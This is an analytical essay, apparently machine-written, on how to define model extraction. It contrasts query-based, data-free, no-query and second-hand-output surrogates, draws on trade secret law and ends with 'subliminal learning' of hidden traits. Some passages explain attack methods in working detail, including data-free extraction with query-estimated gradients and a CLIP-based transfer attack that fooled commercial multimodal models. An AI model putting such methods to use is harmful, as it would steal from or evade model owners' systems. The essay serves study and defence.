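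ATLAS covers such theft under a separate technique, AML.T0025, for exfiltration by traditional cyber means. This separation matches Boenisch's distinction between model theft and model extraction. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft* lists both exfiltration and model extraction as ways for an adversary to get unlimited use of a model without paying its owner.

Side channels are harder to classify. A side channel is a trace that a program leaves as it runs, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the electromagnetic signals the chip gives off. An attacker can use these traces to infer information that the program never outputs. Vassilev and colleagues list side channels as a technique of model extraction, alongside algebra and machine learning. They cite Batina and others, who recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic signals, and Rakin and others, who attacked more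 complex image-processing networks with Rowhammer, a method that exploits electrical disturbances in memory chips to infer secrets stored there. In the Rowhammer attack, the attacker must run a program on the same machine as the model, but the program can run without special privileges.

Side-channel attacks take information from the target, but not from its answers. This fits poorly with the NIST chapter's description of extraction, in which the attacker submits queries. Under the scope rule, side-channel attacks might belong with break-ins, because picking up signals from a chip doesn't obviously exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

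A better reason to count side-channel attacks as extraction may be that the attacker has to reconstruct the model from indirect evidence, as with queries, while a thief who has the file does not. On this definition, extraction means reconstructing a model from any information it leaks while running, and its answers are the most common source. The ATLAS entry for extraction describes only repeated queries through the API, so side-channel attacks don't fit it. OWASP's 2025 entry, like NIST's chapter, mentions side channels as a way to obtain weights and details of the architecture.

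| Source | Required access | Required result | No-query surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (Vassilev and colleagues) | Queries; side channels also count | Details of the architecture or parameters | Substitutes for evasion attacks |
| ATLAS (MITRE), extraction | Repeated queries through the API | A functional copy | A separate technique, under attack staging |
| OWASP, 2025 list | Requests to the target; side channels also count | A partial, shadow or equivalent model, or its weights | No entry |
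| Oliynyk and colleagues | Usually the target's answers | The model's behaviour or an exact property | No class of their own |
| Zhao and colleagues | Queries, even for "data-driven" attacks | A copy; for language models, also training data or prompts | No class of their own |

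## Public and generated data, with and without the target's answers

Training a surrogate requires inputs and labels, which can come from different sources. A builder might download photographs from a public collection and use the target's API to label them. Researchers tend to name their attacks after the inputs alone. In an attack with "surrogate data", the inputs come from outside the target's training set. In a "data-free" attack, a program generates them. The labels come from the target in both, so "extraction using public data" doesn't mean that the builder trained the surrogate without the target's answers.

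| Inputs | Labels from the target | Labels from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Public photographs | Case 1 | Case 3 |
| Generated pictures | Case 2 | Case 4 |

### Public inputs with the target's labels

Papernot and others described an early attack of this kind, substitute training, in 2017. The builder starts with a small set of pictures like those the target classifies, gets the target's label for each and trains a first surrogate on them. This surrogate will be crude, but the builder can use it to choose the next queries. They alter each picture in the direction that changes the surrogate's answer fastest, which moves the picture towards a border between two classes. Then they send the altered pictures to the target, add them to the training set with the target's labels, retrain the surrogate and repeat.

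In *SCME*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a poorly trained surrogate is a poor guide for choosing the next queries. They reran substitute training for comparison with their own method, allowing at most 100,000 queries to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. When they altered pictures to fool the surrogate, the target also gave a wrong answer in roughly 28% to 33% of attempts, compared with about 91% for their own method.

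Orekondy and others dropped the requirement that the pictures resemble the target's training data. In their attack, Knockoff Nets, the builder takes a large general collection such as ImageNet, and an adaptive procedure chooses which pictures to send to the target. Many of these show things the target has no class for. A bird classifier given a picture of a teapot must still divide its probability among birds, and how it does so reveals something about the classifier. *Marich* (2023), which has "using Public Data" in its full title, describes a similar attack that needs only labels. The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with ImageNet pictures from different classes.

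The surrogate's accuracy depends heavily on which public pictures are used to query the target. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used a target that classified 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. The surrogate reached 93.5% when they queried the target with pictures from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger collection, but at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 37.2% with handwritten digits. CIFAR-100's labels are for a different set of classes, so the surrogate could learn CIFAR-10's ten classes only from the target's answers.

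A simpler target was much easier to copy. When Truong and colleagues sent random noise to a classifier of house numbers, the surrogate still got over 84% of real house numbers right. They suggest that for complex tasks, finding a good enough set of pictures may cost the adversary nearly as much as training a model from scratch.

Text models can be copied this way too. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue that preceded ATLAS, includes an attack on Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran. Wallace, Stern and Song gathered text like the services' training data, had the services translate it and trained a substitute on the resulting sentence pairs. The substitute translated almost as well as the commercial systems. Inputs designed to fool it also caused wrong words and dropped sentences on the Google and Systran websites.

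### How data-free extraction works

Truong and colleagues wanted to copy a model without having any suitable pictures. Their method uses a second network, the generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The generator and the surrogate have opposite goals. Training pushes the generator towards pictures on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and pushes the surrogate to agree with the target on those pictures. The procedure goes like this:

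1. The generator produces a batch of pictures. At the start they look like noise.
2. The builder sends them to the target, runs the surrogate on the same pictures and measures the disagreement.
3. The builder adjusts the generator's weights so that its next pictures will produce more disagreement.
4. The builder generates new pictures, queries the target again and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the disagreement.
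5. Steps 1 to 4 repeat until the query budget runs out.

The measure of disagreement for a picture *x* is

$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\,|v_i-s_i|$$

where *K* is the number of classes, *vᵢ* is the target's logit for class *i* and *sᵢ* is the surrogate's. The API returns probabilities, so the builder first has to work back to approximate logits. Most earlier work on distillation compared the probabilities directly, with a measure called KL divergence. Truong and colleagues found that this works less well here. As the surrogate gets closer to the target, the training signal from KL divergence fades, and the generator stops learning where the remaining differences are.

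Step 3 is difficult because the builder can't see inside the target. Normally a training program would trace the disagreement back through both networks to find how each pixel affects it. Truong and colleagues estimate this effect with extra queries instead. They shift the picture by a small amount *ε* in a random direction *u*, query the target again and compute

$$\frac{L(x+\epsilon u)-L(x)}{\epsilon}$$

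If the result is positive, moving the picture in that direction increases the disagreement. Results from one or more random directions give a rough estimate of the best way to change the picture. The builder can then work out how to change the generator's weights to produce such a picture, which takes no queries because the generator is their own. Estimating the effect of changing the picture takes far fewer queries than estimating the effect of changing the weights directly, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, while a generator typically has millions of weights.

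After 2 million queries, the surrogate for house numbers had 0.99 times the target's accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the surrogate needed 20 million queries to reach about 88% accuracy, which was 0.92 times the target's. Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2016 that Google charged 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that price, the 20 million queries would have cost 10,000 dollars.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, adapted the approach to an API that returns only labels. They trained the generator with the surrogate's gradients instead of the target's, reasoning that the surrogate comes to imitate the target as training goes on. The attack took about 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 4 billion for an earlier label-only method. "Data-free" here means only that the attack doesn't use the target's training data. The generator first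 learned what pictures look like from public photographs, which could be unrelated to the target's data, or from computer drawings of overlapping shapes.

The name "data-free extraction" also makes the surrogate sound more independent of the target than it is. In case 1, only the labels come from the target, and the builder's photographs would have been available whatever the target was like. In data-free extraction, the target's answers also shape the pictures. If the company had trained a different classifier, the generator would have learned to produce different pictures, because the surrogate and the target would have disagreed on different inputs.

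### Attacks without any answers from the target

An adversary may be unable to query the target, or may not want to pay for queries or be noticed. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) studies what such an adversary can still do. In its "no-box" threat model, the adversary cannot query the model, has no information about it and cannot access its training set. The adversary has only a small number of images from the same domain, at most 20 in most of the experiments.

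Other researchers use the term "no-box" differently. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) lets the adversary know the target's model class and have a dataset similar to its training data. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) limits the adversary to small samples, on the grounds that someone with as many pictures as the target's developer could train a similar model, and lacking the original training set would then hardly matter. All three definitions exclude queries. The builder in case 3, who has the whole of ImageNet, fits the definition in *Adversarial Example Games* but has far more data than Li and colleagues allow.

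An ordinary classifier trained on only 20 pictures memorises them. Li and colleagues therefore trained auto-encoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and then build a picture from the code. In the version that worked best, the network learns to turn each picture into a prototype of its class. For example, an adversary with ten photographs of lighthouses and ten of trucks chooses one of each as a prototype, then trains the network to turn every lighthouse into the prototype lighthouse and every truck into the prototype truck. To do this, the network must learn to tell lighthouses from trucks.

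To attack a lighthouse picture, the adversary searches for small changes to its pixels that move the output away from the prototype lighthouse and towards the truck. Li and colleagues then ran a second search that pushed the picture's internal code further in the same direction. They tested the method on Clarifai's commercial system for recognising celebrities, which identified every unaltered face correctly but only 15.40% of the altered ones. Each altered face required just ten training pictures. The attack did about as well as one using ArcFace, a face-recognition network that others had trained on a large dataset. On public face-recognition models, Li and colleagues let each pixel change by up to a tenth of its full range, about three times the limit that Liu and colleagues set on CIFAR-10.

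These auto-encoders are not copies of any model. One trained on only ten pictures of faces can't recognise celebrities, and it doesn't output labels. It is useful to the adversary because networks trained on pictures tend to learn some of the same features.

Most adversaries have more to work with than 20 pictures, because they can download large trained models for free. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a surrogate as any model whose parameters the attacker can access and which they use to prepare adversarial examples. The definition sets no condition on what the model was trained on or how closely it resembles the target.

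*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how useful public models can be as surrogates. The targets were language models that also take pictures as input. The surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a public network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that fits it. The attacker starts with a picture of one scene, such as a street, and chooses another scene, such as a market. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the street picture until the CLIP networks represent it much as they would represent the market.

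Earlier attacks of this sort compared only the final layer of each CLIP network. Nie and colleagues found that several of the late layers carry similar meanings, and that some match the targets' internal representations better than the final one. They used all of these layers, randomly switched off parts of the networks during the search, and favoured changes that worked about equally well on all three networks. Across ten commercial models, the attack succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average, with rates of 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods using the same CLIP networks succeeded in 36.2% and 44.0% of attempts, but the best of the six methods the attack was compared with was only 11.6 percentage points behind.

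Nie and colleagues did not query the targets while preparing the pictures. They used captions that a GPT model had written, but a person could have written similar ones. The CLIP networks' weights stayed fixed throughout.

Not every surrogate transfers so well. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports attacks on GPT-4o that succeeded about 13% to 16% of the time with a single public surrogate and 41% to 45% with two or more. When tested on other image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder but 45% and 39% on two encoders of other types. The researchers describe both sets of figures as indicative only. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), a single image classifier was enough to fool two CIFAR-10 targets about 75% of the time, even though both had been trained to resist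 such attacks.

Some resemblance between surrogate and target therefore helps. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Black-Box Transfer*, adversarial examples should generalise if the proxy models are "close enough" to the target. But a model can be close enough because it was trained on similar images. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, classifies attacks without access to the target by the quality of the adversary's data. The low end is an adversary who attacks a medical classifier with only ImageNet data. Even this data can help, because a model trained on unrelated images still learns something about images in general.

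### The replication of GPT-2

The surrogates so far were tools for attacking a target. In 2019, researchers at Brown University built one to do the work of its target, OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had published a technical description and smaller versions, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and impersonate others. The Brown researchers trained and published their own version before OpenAI released the full model.

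*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown replicated GPT-2. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the labels. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and had published the rule for choosing them. The Brown researchers collected links from posts with more than three upvotes, extracted the text, kept the English pages, and removed duplicates and very short documents. They also removed Wikipedia, because many tests of language models draw on it. They modified the published code of another language model, Grover, to match GPT-2's training objective. They estimated that the computing time was worth about $50,000.

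OpenAI hadn't published its exact filtering rules and, according to Gokaslan and colleagues, did not answer their requests for clarification. Even so, they report *perplexities* similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower values are better. Like task accuracy, it doesn't measure whether two models give the same answers.

ATLAS includes the replication as a case study. PromptRiskDB's *GPT-2 Model Replication*, a third-party copy of the record, lists five steps: one of reconnaissance, three of gathering resources, and the training, which is classified as attack staging. None is classified as exfiltration. MITRE uses the case to illustrate training a proxy from gathered artifacts, the technique that involves no queries.

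The older *Case Studies Page* is more explicit. It calls the case model replication and "NOT" model extraction, on the grounds that a replicated model generally has lower fidelity than the original while an extracted one is comparable to it. The conclusion seems right, but the reason given for it doesn't hold up. Many surrogates that learn from a target's answers have low fidelity, such as the one that Truong and colleagues trained with handwritten digits. It would be odd to say that they had not queried the target because the attempt went badly. The *Case Studies Page* also calls the translation attack replication, although in that case the researchers trained the substitute on the target's own output. (ATLAS now uses "replication" for proxies trained through queries, which makes the older record harder to follow.)

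The GPT-2 case differs in where the labels came from. Reddit users chose the web pages, other people wrote them, and the model that OpenAI was holding back supplied none of the training data.

### The argument from information flow

The reasoning behind this distinction can be set out in three premises.

1. Model extraction is a breach of the target's confidentiality.
2. A breach of confidentiality requires confidential information to pass from the target to someone who isn't supposed to have it.
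3. When a builder trains a surrogate without the target's answers, no confidential information passes from the target to the builder.

Training a surrogate without querying the target is not model extraction, because extraction breaches the target's confidentiality and this training does not. The first premise agrees with NIST's taxonomy, which lists extraction among attacks that leak restricted or proprietary information. The second follows from the ordinary meaning of confidentiality. If a stranger guesses the combination of a safe, the owner has a problem even though nobody disclosed the combination.

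To check the third premise in a particular case, one can ask whether the surrogate would be different if the target's parameters had been different. Suppose the company in the six cases had started training from other random weights. Its classifier would be about as accurate but would answer differently on some difficult pictures. In cases 1 and 2, some of those differences would reach the surrogate through its training labels. In case 3, the builder would download the same ImageNet pictures and labels. If they also used the same random starting weights and order of examples, they would end up with exactly the same surrogate.

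The surrogate in case 4 wouldn't change either, if the model that generated the pictures and labels had not learned from the target.

The test has a mathematical form. Let *θ* be the target's confidential parameters, *P* everything the builder can learn without the target, and *r* the builder's random choices. A no-query surrogate is then

$$\hat\theta=A(P,r)$$

where *A* is the training method. Since *θ* doesn't appear, and the random choices have nothing to do with it, the surrogate tells nobody anything about *θ* that they couldn't already have worked out from *P*. In the notation of information theory,

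$$I(\theta;\hat\theta\mid P)=0$$

The symbol *I* stands for mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one quantity by knowing another, and the bar means "given that we already know *P*".

Without that last condition, the mutual information could be large even if the builder had never heard of the company. Independent classifiers tend to share errors because they learned about the same world, so some errors of one can be predicted from the errors of the other. The attack in *Marich* aims to maximise the mutual information between the target and the surrogate over a range of inputs. This is a sensible goal for an attack, but it couldn't serve as a test for copying, because two good classifiers from different companies would also score well on it.

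A surrogate can also depend on the target while receiving little information from it. A query that returns one of 1,000 classes reveals at most about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so querying the target with all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures could reveal up to 13 million bits. Suppose a builder trains 1,000 surrogates on ImageNet's own labels, queries the target with some test pictures and keeps the surrogate that agrees with it best. If the builder uses the answers only to make this choice, the choice reveals at most about 10 bits about the target, the same as a single label. This surrogate depends on the target by the test, because a different target might have led the builder to keep a different one, but it would be misleading to call it a stolen model.

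When applying the test, we should hold the builder's decision to make a surrogate fixed and ask only whether the surrogate's contents would change. This answers the objection that a surrogate can depend on the target in ways that involve no training data. For example, if the company's classifier had been useless, the builder might never have thought of competing with it. But that influence only affects whether the builder starts work, not what the surrogate learns about lighthouses.

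Someone might also object to the first premise, arguing that what matters about extraction is the harm to the owner more than confidentiality.

### The argument from purpose and result

A company that loses customers to an imitation may not care how the imitator trained it. The argument from purpose and result starts from this point of view:

1. Extraction is worth preventing because someone obtains a model that can replace the target or help them attack it, against the owner's wishes.
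2. A builder who never queries the target can have the same intention and obtain an equally useful model.
3. Acts with the same purpose and the same harmful result belong in the same category.

On this argument, training a no-query surrogate in order to replace or attack a particular target is extraction.

People imply this position more often than they defend it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of failures in AI systems, describes how the Brown researchers replicated GPT-2 using published information and open-source materials, and classifies the case as "Model theft" (AVID, 2023). The entry doesn't explain this classification, but it does comment on the result, saying that a bad actor could have done the same and used the model for harmful purposes.

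Liu and colleagues define model extraction attacks partly by purpose, describing them as attacks that fool a target with adversarial examples prepared on a substitute. The CLIP attack would qualify under that description alone. But they also say that the attacker trains the substitute by simulating the target's outputs, so they don't define extraction by purpose alone.

Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) supports the first premise. It reports that, in the company's experience, model stealing led to evasion and was not the attacker's end goal. If evasion is the real danger, an adversary who achieves it with public models has reached the same end in fewer steps. The figures that Nie and colleagues report show that this is possible in practice.

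If purpose decides what counts as extraction, two people could train the same network on ImageNet with the same random choices, end up with identical files, and only one of them would have extracted the company's model. A student doing an exercise would not have, but someone planning to fool the company's classifier would. The law often does treat identical acts differently because of intent. Carrying a crowbar is legal, but carrying one in order to break into a house may not be. That intent makes the person a would-be burglar, but it doesn't mean they stole the crowbar. Similarly, an adversary who prepares adversarial examples on a public model is preparing what security researchers call an evasion attack, rather than extracting the company's model.

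Judging extraction by its results is too broad. A competitor who trains a better classifier on their own photographs may take all of the company's customers, which would hurt the company more than most thefts. CLIP would also count as an extracted version of ten commercial models, though its developers weren't copying any of them. And the auto-encoders of Li and colleagues helped to defeat a celebrity recogniser, though they couldn't recognise celebrities. The adversary achieved the purpose of reconnaissance without obtaining anything like the target.

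A narrower version of the argument would cover only surrogates meant to reproduce a particular model that its owner has deliberately withheld. This fits the GPT-2 case and excludes CLIP and ordinary competitors. It has some force, since OpenAI wanted to keep others from having such a capability for a time, and the replication worked against that. But OpenAI lost its position as the only holder of such a model, not any secret about GPT-2's weights. Gokaslan and colleagues instead argued that since two master's students with no experience in language modelling had managed the replication, many others could too, and that delaying the release offered little protection.

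The harms also differ somewhat. Sanyal and colleagues point out that a stolen model can help adversaries identify or even reconstruct records in the target's training data. A surrogate trained on ImageNet's labels can't reveal whether a patient's scan was among the company's private pictures, because it received no information about them. Adversarial examples can work on several models because the models have something in common, but a leak about training data has to come from the model trained on that data.

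Purpose and result are still useful for other tasks, such as deciding what to include in a list of threats. An organisation that keeps one, such as AVID, has good reason to include the GPT-2 case, because readers need to know that withholding a model's weights won't necessarily prevent others from building something similar. "Replication" would describe the case better than "theft", which implies that someone took something.

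### When the owner has published part of the recipe

The GPT-2 replication still relied on information and software from OpenAI. The Brown researchers based their replica on the model size, training objective and rule for selecting web pages that OpenAI had published. They also used GPT-2's encoder, which splits text into the pieces a language model works with. OpenAI had released it along with the smaller models.

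The test varies the target's trained parameters and keeps its published recipe fixed. If OpenAI had trained the same design from different random starting weights, the published description would have been the same, and so would the replica. The replica therefore depended on the recipe but not on the resulting parameters. OpenAI had chosen to publish the recipe, so using it breached no confidentiality. In the mathematical version, the published details belong to *P*.

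MITRE treats publication as a risk that the owner can control. For proxies trained from gathered artifacts, it lists two mitigations: limiting the release of model artifacts, and limiting the release of technical information about a model and its training data. Either could make an adversary's proxy less accurate. Neither involves the API, and a company that publishes its methods has to accept that others may use them.

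The answer changes if the details were secret. Suppose an employee leaks the company's unpublished training settings, and the builder uses them to train a classifier on ImageNet's labels. The surrogate still wouldn't depend on the target's weights, but it would depend on the company's confidential information. This is a theft of documents, and calling it model extraction would add nothing, because the builder used neither the model's answers nor any other trace of its operation.

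Suppose the builder discovers the target's architecture by querying it, as Shen and colleagues did with small networks, and then trains a network with the same architecture on public labels. Recovering the architecture was a partial extraction, because this time the information came from the running model. The trained surrogate gives its own answers, not the target's, and is a no-query surrogate in every respect except its architecture. To catch such a case, the test has to cover all the target's confidential properties, not just its weights.

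MITRE's own attack on a commercial face-identification service, also on the *Case Studies Page*, is similarly mixed. The team used a valid account to find out which people the service could recognise, then built a proxy from open-source data and used it to design a physical patch that made the service mistake one person for another. The list of people came from the service and presumably guided the design, but according to the entry, the proxy's data did not come from the service. Many APIs publish their lists of classes in their documentation, and consulting a published list is not a breach.

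### Independent derivation in trade secret law

US trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Under 18 U.S.C. 1839, information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The weights of a commercial classifier could meet both conditions. The statute prohibits misappropriation, which includes acquiring the secret by "improper means" such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy, but it doesn't give the owner a monopoly on the information.

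The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a definition of improper means that expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering. Independent derivation means working the secret out for oneself. If two chemists in different firms discover the same process, each firm can use it and keep treating it as a trade secret. The builder in case 3 is in an even stronger position than the second chemist, because their weights do a similar job to the company's but are different.

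The Supreme Court described reverse engineering in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) as starting with a known product and working backward to find out how it was developed or manufactured. For example, a person might buy a competitor's machine and take it apart. Cases 1 and 2 resemble this, since the builder starts with answers that the company sells and works backward to a model that would give them. The person who takes a product apart gets information from it, but the statute doesn't treat this as improper in itself.

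The statute supports the argument from information flow only in part. Under the statute, independent work takes nothing from the owner, whatever the competitor's motives and however much business the owner loses. But the statute also allows some methods that take information from the product. Extraction in the technical sense is therefore not necessarily misappropriation, because a builder could extract a model without acquiring a trade secret by improper means. Contracts complicate this, because many companies' terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer a service.

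Patent law is closer to the argument from result. Someone who makes or uses a patented invention without permission generally infringes the patent even if they invented it independently, with limited exceptions for earlier commercial use. In return, the inventor has to disclose the invention, and the protection ends after a fixed term. A company that keeps its weights secret has not made that disclosure, which weakens its claim to protection from people who build something similar on their own.

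## Training on the target's outputs without querying it

A builder can learn from the target's answers without requesting any of them. Suppose a travel website pays the company to label 100,000 holiday photographs, then posts the photographs online with the probabilities the company returned. The builder in case 5 downloads this collection and trains a surrogate on it. The company's records show 100,000 requests from the website and none from the builder.

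The surrogate still depends on the target, since a different target would have given the website different labels to post. If the builder had sent the same photographs to the API themselves, they would have got the same training set and, with the same random choices, the same surrogate. Both surrogates would therefore contain the same information from the target.

It matters who published the answers. A company that prints sample answers in its documentation, as OpenAI did in its description of GPT-2, has given them to everyone. The travel website, however, bought its answers one by one from a company that wanted to keep its parameters secret, and 100,000 answers together reveal a good deal about what those parameters do.

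### Four routes into a training set

Some builders collect published answers on purpose. ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, was a popular source in 2023. Newer collections also include reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each entry in S1, a collection used in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), has a question, the reasoning and a final answer. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that several datasets of reasoning by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear source for the outputs.

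Builders may also be able to buy conversation logs. Qian describes "transfer stations", servers that relay Chinese customers' requests to Claude and return the answers, often for about a tenth of the official price. The operator can keep every prompt and response. Logs of programming work are especially useful for training because they contain long chains of reasoning and results that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers have said that operators sell access only to attract customers and make their profit from the logs, but Qian considers it unverified that operators systematically collect and sell them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported in September that foreign actors had been buying logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts, but it didn't name a buyer or a seller.

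A buyer who trains on such logs can't be sure that they contain the target's answers, because an operator can send a request to a cheaper model and relabel the result. Qian cites a German research centre's audit of 17 proxy services, in which a model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37.00% on a medical test, compared with 83.82% through Google's official API.

A developer can also train on the target's outputs by accident. Language models are trained on text from enormous numbers of web pages, and chatbots wrote some of those pages. The developer may suspect this but not know which pages they are. Often the developer has the target's output without the prompt that produced it, because people who publish generated articles rarely publish their prompts.

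Finally, a builder can generate training data with a model that itself learned from the target. This may have happened. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi-K2 model on data extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tom's Hardware repeats a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. If both claims are right, and K2.5 kept some of what K2 had learned, information from GPT-4o may have reached Inkling through the Kimi models.

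Neither link is certain. The advisory makes at least one error about dates, since it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Still, such chains are probably common. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, described in the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Chinese firms and universities had used OpenAI models and other US tools to build training data for Qwen and other systems. Anyone who generates data with one of these systems may add a link to the chain without knowing it.

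Information about the target can only stay the same or shrink along a chain. Let *θ* be the target's parameters, *Y* its answers, *θ′* the parameters of the intermediate model and *θ̂* those of the final surrogate. *P* is again everything the builder could learn without the target, so it doesn't include *Y*, even if *Y* is on a public website. If nothing else about *θ* enters along the way, then

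$$I(\theta;\hat\theta\mid P)\ \le\ I(\theta;\theta'\mid P)\ \le\ I(\theta;Y\mid P)$$

Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. The final surrogate may still be more accurate than the intermediate model, since it can learn from other sources too, and the information it inherits from the target isn't always trivial. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher can recite its proprietary training data, a student trained on the teacher's outputs is exposed to that data. The student could then pass it on to the next model in the chain.

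| Route | Information from the target | Who chose the inputs | Did the builder know? | Was an agreement broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transcripts | Yes | The people who shared them | Yes | Depends on the terms the sharers and the builder accepted |
| Bought logs | Yes, if the logs are genuine | The reseller's customers | Yes, or believed so | Often by the reseller |
| Web text | Yes, but perhaps very little | Strangers | Often not | Usually not by the builder |
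| Distilled intermediate model | Yes, but no more than the intermediate model had | Whoever queried the target; the builder chose only the inputs to the intermediate model | Sometimes | Perhaps by whoever queried the target |

### Which definitions count second-hand outputs

A definition that requires the adversary to query the target excludes all four routes. MITRE's entry on extraction has this requirement, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues define extraction with the adversary sending the inputs. The US advisory similarly says that companies route distillation requests through APIs, cloud providers and resellers. A definition that requires only information from the target includes all four routes. Distillation is commonly defined this way, as in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, which describes it as training small models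 on the outputs of larger ones, whoever requested those outputs.

Under the query requirement, one firm could query the target and sell the answers to another firm, which then trains a surrogate on them, and neither would have extracted a model. The seller never trained one, and the buyer never sent a query. Yet the buyer has the same surrogate as the builder in case 1.

The two firms can be treated as a single adversary if the buyer ordered the queries, since the seller then acts on the buyer's behalf. This reasoning doesn't apply to a reseller's logs, because the customers who wrote the prompts wanted help with their code and had no part in a plan to copy anything.

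A definition of extraction attack that requires only a flow of information from the target to the surrogate is too broad. It would cover a developer whose web crawl happened to include a few of the target's answers, even if the developer had never heard of the target. "Attack" seems the wrong word for that, because whether someone is an attacker depends partly on what they knew and intended. The flow of information bears on whether the surrogate contains anything copied from the target, which can happen without its builder having attacked anyone.

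That still leaves the question of how much information is enough, which depends on what second-hand outputs can teach.

### Imitation models

A builder who can't choose the inputs learns less from each answer, like the learner who had to locate a boundary on a line from random points. Relying on second-hand outputs also rules out several of the attacks described earlier, because those outputs are unlikely to include the responses the attacks need. Truong and colleagues' generator needs the target's response to each new picture, and the attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights need queries close to the points where its output bends.

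Early evidence comes from language models trained to imitate ChatGPT, such as Vicuna, which a team of university researchers released in March 2023. They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, and estimated that training the larger version cost about $300. When they had GPT-4 grade both models' answers, Vicuna got more than 90% of ChatGPT's score.

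Gudibande and others disputed such results later that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from shared conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed that the imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without much of its ability, a gap that raters couldn't easily see if they didn't check the facts. More imitation data brought little or no improvement on tasks that the shared conversations didn't cover well, while starting from a larger model helped a lot.

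In the same study, Gudibande and others had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers like those in one test of factual knowledge. A model fine-tuned on this small set did much better on that test than one fine-tuned on the large, mixed collection. So ChatGPT's answers could transfer ability when the inputs matched the task. A builder who queries the target can choose inputs that match, but one who relies on other people's conversations is limited to what those people asked.

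These were small models by today's standards, and the shared conversations contained no long reasoning texts. S1, the collection of reasoning mentioned above, suggests that second-hand outputs can now do more. Muennighoff and others built it in 2025 from 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on it, the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about a quarter of the problems to half. They had queried Gemini themselves, but they published the collection, so anyone who downloads it can do the same training without sending Google a request.

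It isn't clear how much of that improvement comes from information about Gemini. A thousand examples are very few for teaching a model mathematics, and Qwen's training had already included a great deal of it. The examples may mostly have taught Qwen to write out its reasoning at length, and correct reasoning from another source might have taught that equally well.

### Subliminal learning

Imitation models learn things that a reader could find in the transcripts. In 2025 Cloud and others described a less visible kind of transfer, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy was not given the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named the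 owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

Cloud and others did not find the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models, a base model being the network that developers start from when they fine-tune. They also gave a mathematical reason for this condition. In simplified form, suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, the two models' outputs now differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. If we train the student to reduce the squared difference, a small step changes its weights by a positive multiple of *Jᵀ J*Δ. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

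$$\Delta\cdot J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

The result is never negative, so no such step moves the student against the direction the teacher moved, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers the teacher generated can therefore give the student the teacher's liking for owls. If the student had started from different weights, its *J* would differ and the argument wouldn't apply.

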